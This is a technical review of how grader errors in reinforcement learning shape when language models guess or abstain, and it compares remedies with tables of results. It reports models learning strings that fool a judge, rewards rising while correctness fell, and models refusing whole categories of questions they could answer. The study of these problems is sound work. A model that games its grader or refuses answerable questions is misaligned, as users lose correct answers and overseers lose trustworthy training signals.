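Outsiders cannot trace a released model's guessing to errors in the graders used to train it, because laboratories rarely publish those graders' error rates and several other causes would produce the same behaviour.

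The simplest explanation is the scoring rule, because binary grading rewards guessing even when the grader is perfect. Mohamadi and colleagues blame training that rewards any answer over none. That is plausible, but they tested finished models without examining how developers had trained them. Binary rewards, a lenient grader or poor confidence estimates would explain their results equally well.

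Kalai and colleagues also trace guessing to pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word. In a simplified setting, they prove that a well-calibrated model will make up facts at a rate at least about equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This can explain where fabrications come from, but it can't easily explain how the hallucination rate of Google's models fell from about 85% to 4% in roughly a year. The rate covers only questions that the model failed to answer correctly, so learning more facts wouldn't by itself lower it. Google probably changed something in later training, but the leaderboard can't show whether it rewarded abstention, used a stricter grader, fine-tuned on examples of "I don't know" or did something else.

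Another candidate is preference training, in which a model learns from choices between pairs of replies. Moon compared saved versions of four open models from before and after this stage. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy grew by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. Grader error could explain this if whoever chose between the replies favoured confident ones, but Moon didn't test that. Preference training also improved all four models' scores under the stated rule, so greater overconfidence on one test didn't mean worse decisions about when to answer on another.

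A public test could also miss the effect of a lenient training grader. If the test's grader makes the same mistakes as the training grader, it will accept some of the wrong answers that training encouraged, and the model will look more accurate than it is. Correct reference answers reduce this risk.

Abstention rates for each kind of question would be more informative than overall rates. Binary grading encourages guessing on every topic, whereas models trained with strict judges in Yue and Vance's experiments learned to refuse one category of questions they could answer. Outsiders can look for such a category by asking a released model the same questions twice, once as usual and once with an instruction to guess. Kalai and colleagues' figures for GPT-5-mini allow this comparison for SimpleQA as a whole. When the prompt stated that wrong answers carried no penalty, abstention fell from 63.2%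 to 1.5% and accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, so the model had mostly been declining questions it couldn't answer. In Yue and Vance's test on the capitals of former states, at least 90% of the additional answers were right. GPT-5-mini's average could hide a similar category, but nobody seems to have published a breakdown by kind of question.

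## Remedies and how well they work

A grader's errors change the average score for answering but not the fixed credit for "I don't know", so they shift the confidence at which the two are equal. Developers can correct for this by adjusting the credit for abstaining. If the grader accepts wrong answers at rate α and rejects right ones at rate β, and an accepted answer scores 1 and a rejected one 0, then an answer whose chance of being right equals the intended threshold t scores α + (1 − α − β)t on average. When abstaining earns that same credit, answering has the higher average score only if the chance of being right is above t.

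### Resetting the credit for abstaining

For the example judge, with α = 0.336 and β = 0.162, the corrected credit at t = 0.5 is 0.336 + 0.502 × 0.5, or about 0.59. A strict grader needs the credit lowered instead. The rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones needs about 0.45. At t = 0.9, both graders made it best to refuse every question, and lowering the credit to 0.79 for the judge and 0.81 for the checker would restore the incentive to answer. If the grader also marks a share m of abstentions wrong, dividing the credit by 1 − m compensates.

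Standard GRPO can cancel such a correction when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group with one answer and one abstention, the example judge's threshold stays at 0.33 whether the credit is 0.5 or 0.59. Control through the abstention reward can also be coarse. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* trained Qwen2.5-7B separately with abstention rewards between −1 and 0, where a right answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1. At −1 the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9, which sets the threshold t at only 0.05, it abstained far more, and raising the reward further made little consistent difference.

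Yue and Vance left out the division, raised the credit to 0.85 and kept the judges at their lenient default cut. The table compares the results on new PopQA questions with those of the strict cut, at which the judge accepts 35% of the untrained model's answers. They used only the answer key to determine which answers were right.

| Student and grader | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Known former-state capitals refused |
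|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, answer key, credit 0.85 | 46% | 16% | 38% | 8% |
| Qwen, Qwen3.5 judge, credit 0.85 | 50% | 33% | 17% | 5% |
| Qwen, Qwen3.5 judge, 35% cut | 33% | 4% | 63% | 82% |
| Llama, answer key, credit 0.85 | 69% | 16% | 15% | 14% |
| Llama, Qwen3.5 judge, credit 0.85 | 69% | 26% | 5% | 1% |
| Llama, Qwen3.5 judge, 35% cut | 36% | 3% | 61% | 98% |

The higher credit left about eight times as many wrong answers as the strict cut, but kept far more right answers and almost all the former-state capitals. If an abstention is worth half a point, the Qwen model scores better with the strict cut (64.5 points per 100 questions versus 58.5), and the Llama model scores better with the higher credit (71.5 versus 66.5). Each grader had only one or two runs at the higher credit.

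The formula predicts much more caution. With this judge's error rates, credits of 0.62 for Qwen and 0.68 for Llama should have been enough to restore a threshold of 0.5. A credit of 0.85 should have raised the threshold to 0.91 for Qwen and 0.95 for Llama. When a strict cut produced thresholds that high, Qwen abstained on more than 60% of questions, compared with 17% here.

The training recipe probably explains part of the shortfall. Even with the answer key, raising the credit from 0.5 to 0.85 left Qwen's abstention at 38% and raised Llama's only from 10% to 15%. Leaving out the division makes the rewards smaller relative to the penalty for drifting from the original model, so the rewards may have been too weak to change the students much.

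But the judge also made a difference, since Qwen abstained less than half as often with the judge as with the key. A constant credit can correct only for average error rates, and a judge's errors vary between questions. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of wrong answers to one kind of question and 10% to another, and rejects 10% of right answers to both. If wrong answers are split evenly between the two kinds, the average α is 0.4, so the corrected credit at t = 0.5 is 0.65. On the questions where the judge is lenient, guessing still always scores better on average than abstaining, because even wrong answers earn an average of 0.7. On the other questions, the threshold for answering rises from 0.5 to 0.69. The correction therefore makes the model too cautious on questions where the incentive was already right, and still leaves it guessing on the rest. Separate credits of 0.8 and 0.5 would work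 only if developers could tell the two kinds of question apart. And if a judge accepts a particular wrong answer every time, no credit below 1 makes abstaining score better than giving that answer.

### Correcting the reward for an answer

El Mansouri and colleagues change the rewards for answers and leave the credit for abstaining as it is. An accepted answer earns (1 − α)/(1 − α − β) and a rejected one earns −α/(1 − α − β). For the example judge, these are about 1.32 and −0.67. A right answer then earns exactly 1 on average and a wrong one exactly 0, as with a perfect grader, so an uncorrected credit of t gives a threshold of t. This method is equivalent to correcting the credit, but on a different scale, and it fails in the same way when error rates vary between questions. It also makes training noisier, because the gap between the rewards for accepted and rejected answers is larger. With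 this judge the gap is about 2 instead of 1, and it grows without limit as α + β approaches 1.

To estimate the rates, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the GSM8K training problems and made half of the right answers wrong by changing their numbers. This gave 747 answers of each kind, enough by their own bound to estimate 1 − α − β to within about a quarter of its value. They then trained two small models using off-the-shelf reward models as graders.

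| Model | Reward model | α | β | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020 | 0.392 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020 | 0.392 | 52.5% | 59.2% |

These runs left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When the division was included, correcting only the rewards lowered Qwen's accuracy from 76.5% to 72.8% with one of the reward models. Also removing the extra variance that the grader's errors add raised accuracy to 79.1%. On programming tasks, the gains were at most 1.5 points.

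El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, which would make it helpful even with a good grader. When they injected random errors at known rates, the Llama model reached 71.0% with the correction, higher than the 65.7% it reached with clean rewards.

Cai and colleagues developed a correction that needs only β. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a small model can estimate β during training by rechecking about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. In an experiment with injected false rejections that depended on the answer's format, the correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real graders, it gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule-based reward. In another experiment, the correction failed outright, even with the true error rates. Some reference answers in that experiment were wrong answers taken from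 the model's own mistakes, so the grading errors depended on the question.

None of these runs allowed the model to abstain, so the corrections have improved accuracy but nobody has shown that they restore a threshold.

### Giving the grader more to work with

Making the grader more accurate reduces the need to correct for its errors. In Yue and Vance's experiments, showing the small Qwen3.5 judge the reference answer raised PopQA scores, measured with the true verdicts, from 65.5 to 72.6 for the trained Qwen model and from 81.7 to 85.9 for the trained Llama model. Both models also did slightly better than with the answer key, probably because a judge can recognise a right answer in unfamiliar wording. On NQ-open, however, one of the two Qwen runs still ended with the model refusing every question.

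Claude Sonnet 5.5, judging without references, did about as well, with 72.8 and 84.2, but a single training run can call the judge up to 30,720 times.

*TinyV* addresses false rejections by rule-based checkers by sending each rejected answer to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which can overrule the rejection. *Checking the Checkers* reports that this raises accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and adds 6% to the time per training step. A similar combination of rules and a model in *From Accuracy to Robustness* gained 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%.

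Giving rejected answers a second chance can only lower β and can only raise α. Suppose the rule-based checker has rates α₁ and β₁, and the second model has rates α₂ and β₂ on the answers that reach it. The combined rates are

α = α₁ + (1 − α₁)α₂ and β = β₁β₂.

The table shows the effective threshold at t = 0.5 for a checker paired with different second models. The checker accepts no wrong answers and rejects 22% of right ones, as the rule-based checkers did on the hardest mathematics set.

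| Second model | α₂ | β₂ | Combined α | Combined β | Effective threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Strict (rates estimated from *From Accuracy to Robustness*) | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Lenient (the example judge's rates) | 0.336 | 0.162 | 0.336 | 0.036 | 0.26 |

The strict second model nearly restores the intended threshold. The lenient one recovers more of the right answers but replaces a moderate incentive to abstain with a larger incentive to guess. With a β₂ of 0.16, an α₂ above about 0.24 would leave the threshold further from 0.5 than having no second model. A developer would therefore most need to know *TinyV*'s own α, which *Checking the Checkers* notes is unreported. Improved accuracy doesn't show that a second model improves the incentive, because a model that must always answer gains when more right answers are accepted and has no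 abstentions to lose.

The rule-based checker also doesn't protect against a model that learns to fool the second stage, since any answer it rejects goes on to that stage. Developers can train a judge to resist known tricks. In one experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, fine-tuning a judge on short strings that had fooled it cut the false acceptances during training from an average of 655 to 42. But another search found new strings that the fine-tuned judges accepted 9–31% of the time.

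### Rewarding agreement with the model's own samples

Yue and Vance also tried training without a judge or an answer key. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each of the 750 training questions. If at least 20 of the 32 agreed, that answer became the question's key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned anything. Sampling the 24,000 short answers needed less computation than running a judge throughout training.

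| Model and questions | Score, own votes | Score, answer key | Agreeing samples at which answers are right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 71.2 | 71.4 | 13 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 65.9 | 69.3 | 29 |
| Qwen, NQ-open | 57.7 | 55.1 | 23 |
| Llama, PopQA | 82.9 | 83.7 | 8 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 80.5 | 81.0 | 16 |
| Llama, NQ-open | 60.9 | 59.8 | 14 |

On average, the models trained on their own votes scored 0.2 points below those trained with the answer key. If the six rows count as a sample of possible models and question sets, the 95% interval for that difference is −2.3 to +1.9 points. None of the 18 runs trained on votes collapsed, but four of Qwen's six answer-key runs on NQ-open did, and the score reported for those runs excludes them. Qwen refused to name 9% of the former-state capitals it had previously been able to name, and Llama refused 11%.

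To explain why a grader with no outside knowledge does so well, Yue and Vance compared each trained model with its untrained version. They made the untrained version abstain on the same share of questions by declining those where its samples agreed least. Models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points lower than the untrained versions using this rule. So training with the key hadn't made them any better at choosing which new questions to decline than their own samples could. A good grader's knowledge added only about one extra corrected answer per hundred new questions.

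The method failed for Qwen on TriviaQA because the model was overconfident. When 20 to 25 of its samples agreed, the shared answer was right only 47% of the time, so the votes rewarded more wrong answers than right ones in that range. The trained model abstained on just 12% of questions and gave 28 wrong answers per 100. Requiring 27 agreeing samples fixed this in two runs, which scored 0.4 points above the answer key. But a stricter vote can make a model abstain too often. On PopQA, requiring all 32 samples to agree made Llama abstain on 59% of the questions about former-state capitals whose answers it had known.

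Choosing the cutoff requires some labelled answers, to find the number of agreeing samples at which the model is right half the time. A hundred labels give only a rough estimate. For Qwen on TriviaQA, it would be about 25 agreeing samples, with a likely range of 15 to 31.

Long training is another risk. *Checking the Checkers* describes a run that used the majority answer among the model's current replies as the answer key. Within about 260 steps, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 while the rewards themselves kept rising. Yue and Vance avoided this feedback by fixing the votes before training. They also trained for only 120 steps and penalised drift from the original model, so their results don't show how well the method would work in a longer run or with a weaker penalty.

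### Setting a confidence threshold after training

If training never rewards abstention, the grader can't shift the incentive to abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* trains a model only to answer correctly, then withholds answers whose confidence score falls below a threshold. Developers can change the threshold without retraining.

Two kinds of confidence score worked well. Semantic entropy takes ten extra samples and measures how much their meanings vary. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. The experimenters tested both on three models and three sets of trivia questions, comparing them with models trained to abstain using Wei and colleagues' ternary reward. For a fair comparison, they set each threshold so that both methods answered the same number of questions.

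| Method, answering as many questions as the ternary-reward model | Average share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Ternary reward, with 0 for abstaining | 26.9% |
| Original model with a probe | 31.5% |
| Accuracy training, then semantic entropy | 27.4% |
| Accuracy training, then a probe | 26.0% |

Across three settings of the abstention reward, accuracy training with a probe had an average error rate 1.5 points lower than training with the ternary reward, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before answering. On the other two models, accuracy training with a probe had a slightly higher error rate. These results suggest that training a model to abstain gave no clear benefit over choosing its most confident answers.

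Yue and Vance's results support the same conclusion. They fitted a probe to an untrained model's answers to the 750 labelled training questions and used it to decide when to abstain. The probe scored within 0.4 points of reinforcement learning with the answer key on PopQA and TriviaQA, and four to six points higher on NQ-open.

If a fallible grader supplies the labels, its errors can still affect the probe, which learns to predict whether the grader will accept an answer. A developer using the example judge would have to set the probe's threshold at about 0.59, the same figure as the corrected credit, to get a real threshold of 0.5. A probe could also learn a judge's bias against a whole category, such as former states. But these mistakes are easier to reverse than mistakes in training, because the model still produces the answers. A developer can check the scores against a few hundred human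 labels and refit the probe or move the threshold.

The accuracy training needs a grader too. The experimenters used a judge that saw the reference answers, and they didn't test the method with a poor judge. The training also weakened Llama's own confidence signals, though a probe refitted afterwards recovered most of what was lost.

### Training a model for each penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues' method, Reinforced Hesitation, keeps abstention in training but trains a separate model for each penalty. With a penalty of λ for a wrong answer, the intended confidence threshold for answering is λ/(1 + λ). On the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics, raising λ from 0 to 10 cut the share of problems that Qwen3.5-4B answered wrongly from 11.4% to 2.75%. Abstention rose from almost nothing to 34%, and accuracy on the problems it answered rose from 88.6% to 95.8%.

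Training one model and stating the penalty in the prompt worked much less well. The single model's abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 for the separate models. Developers who want several levels of caution therefore need several training runs. They can partly make up for this by querying the most cautious model first and moving to a less cautious one whenever it abstains. On MATH, a chain of four models answered 88.5% of problems correctly and 6.9% wrongly, using an average of 1.5 queries per problem.

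This method changes the intended threshold but does not correct grader errors, which become more harmful as the penalty rises. At λ = 10, if the grader rejects more than about 9% of right answers, the best policy is to refuse everything. Mohamadi and colleagues used tasks whose answers a program can check exactly, and they leave other kinds of task to future work. Even with exact grading, a model trained on logic puzzles at λ = 20 eventually refused every puzzle. At λ = 10, another model abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80 but on only 10% by step 300, so a developer who had stopped the run early would have wrongly concluded that the model had settled into abstaining.

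### Auditing by kind of question

Yue and Vance recommend a check before training, because the other remedies work on averages, which hide a lost category. The developer samples the untrained model many times, keeps the answers the model gives almost every time, and counts how many of them the judge rejects in each category. This requires no labels, because such consistent answers are usually right. When at least 31 of 32 samples agreed, the answer was right 92% of the time for Llama and 89% for Qwen. At the 35% cut, the judges rejected 75% of the consistent answers about former states, compared with 46% of all consistent answers for Llama and 39% for Qwen.

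Yue and Vance tested the count against the trained Llama models' refusals on 2,569 new PopQA questions. The rank correlation across ten kinds of question was 0.65 at the 35% cut, 0.50 at a looser cut that accepted half of the answers, and 0.14 at the cut where the judge accepted as many answers as the key. Llama abstained much less at that last cut, which left few refusals to rank. But a developer would be most likely to choose that cut, and two of the four judges had already made Llama lose about 40% of its answers about the capitals of former states there.

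The count also depends on using fine enough categories. Questions about capitals had the lowest rejection rate of the ten kinds, 18%, because most of the ones in training were about familiar countries. On the fresh questions, which were mostly about little-known places and former states, the models refused 87% of the capitals they had been sure of. An audit with a single category for capitals would have rated it the safest. PopQA labels each question by type, but most training data has no such labels.

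After training, the developer can break refusals down by type of question and block the words "I don't know" to check whether the model still has the answers it withholds. Only a few verdicts may need correcting, since in the hand-edited runs the verdicts on just twelve training answers determined whether the model answered questions about the capitals of former states. But the experimenters already knew which category to edit, and nobody has tested the full process of auditing the model to find a category it has stopped answering, correcting the verdicts and training again.

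### Costs and labels

The last column gives Yue and Vance's PopQA scores for Qwen and Llama for each remedy they tested at the usual credit of 0.5. For comparison, the untrained models scored 65.3 and 80.7, and models trained with the answer key scored 71.4 and 83.7.

| Remedy | Error addressed | Labels needed | Main extra cost | PopQA scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the abstention credit | Average α and β | A sample, to estimate both rates | Very little | |
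| Correct the rewards for answers | Average α and β | A sample, to estimate both rates | Noisier training | |
| Recheck rejected answers with a small model | False rejections | A reference for every question | 6–26% more training time | |
| Show the judge the reference | Both | A reference for every question | Judge calls throughout training | 72.6, 85.9 |
| Reward the model's own votes | Both, by replacing the judge | A sample, to set the cut | 32 samples per training question | 71.2, 82.9 |
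| Set a threshold with a probe | The shifted incentive to abstain | Several hundred labelled answers | Very little per question | 71.6, 83.4 |
| Train a model for each penalty | Neither | A reference for every question | One training run per penalty | |
| Audit by kind of question | False rejections concentrated in a category | None for the count before training | Sampling and judging once | |

The three remedies with scores are within about three points of one another, so a developer's choice may depend more on which labels they already have than on the scores. When every question had a reference, showing it to the judge worked best. With 750 labelled questions, a probe on the untrained model did as well as reinforcement learning with the answer key, and the probe's threshold can be changed later. All these scores come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answering short questions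 about well-known subjects.
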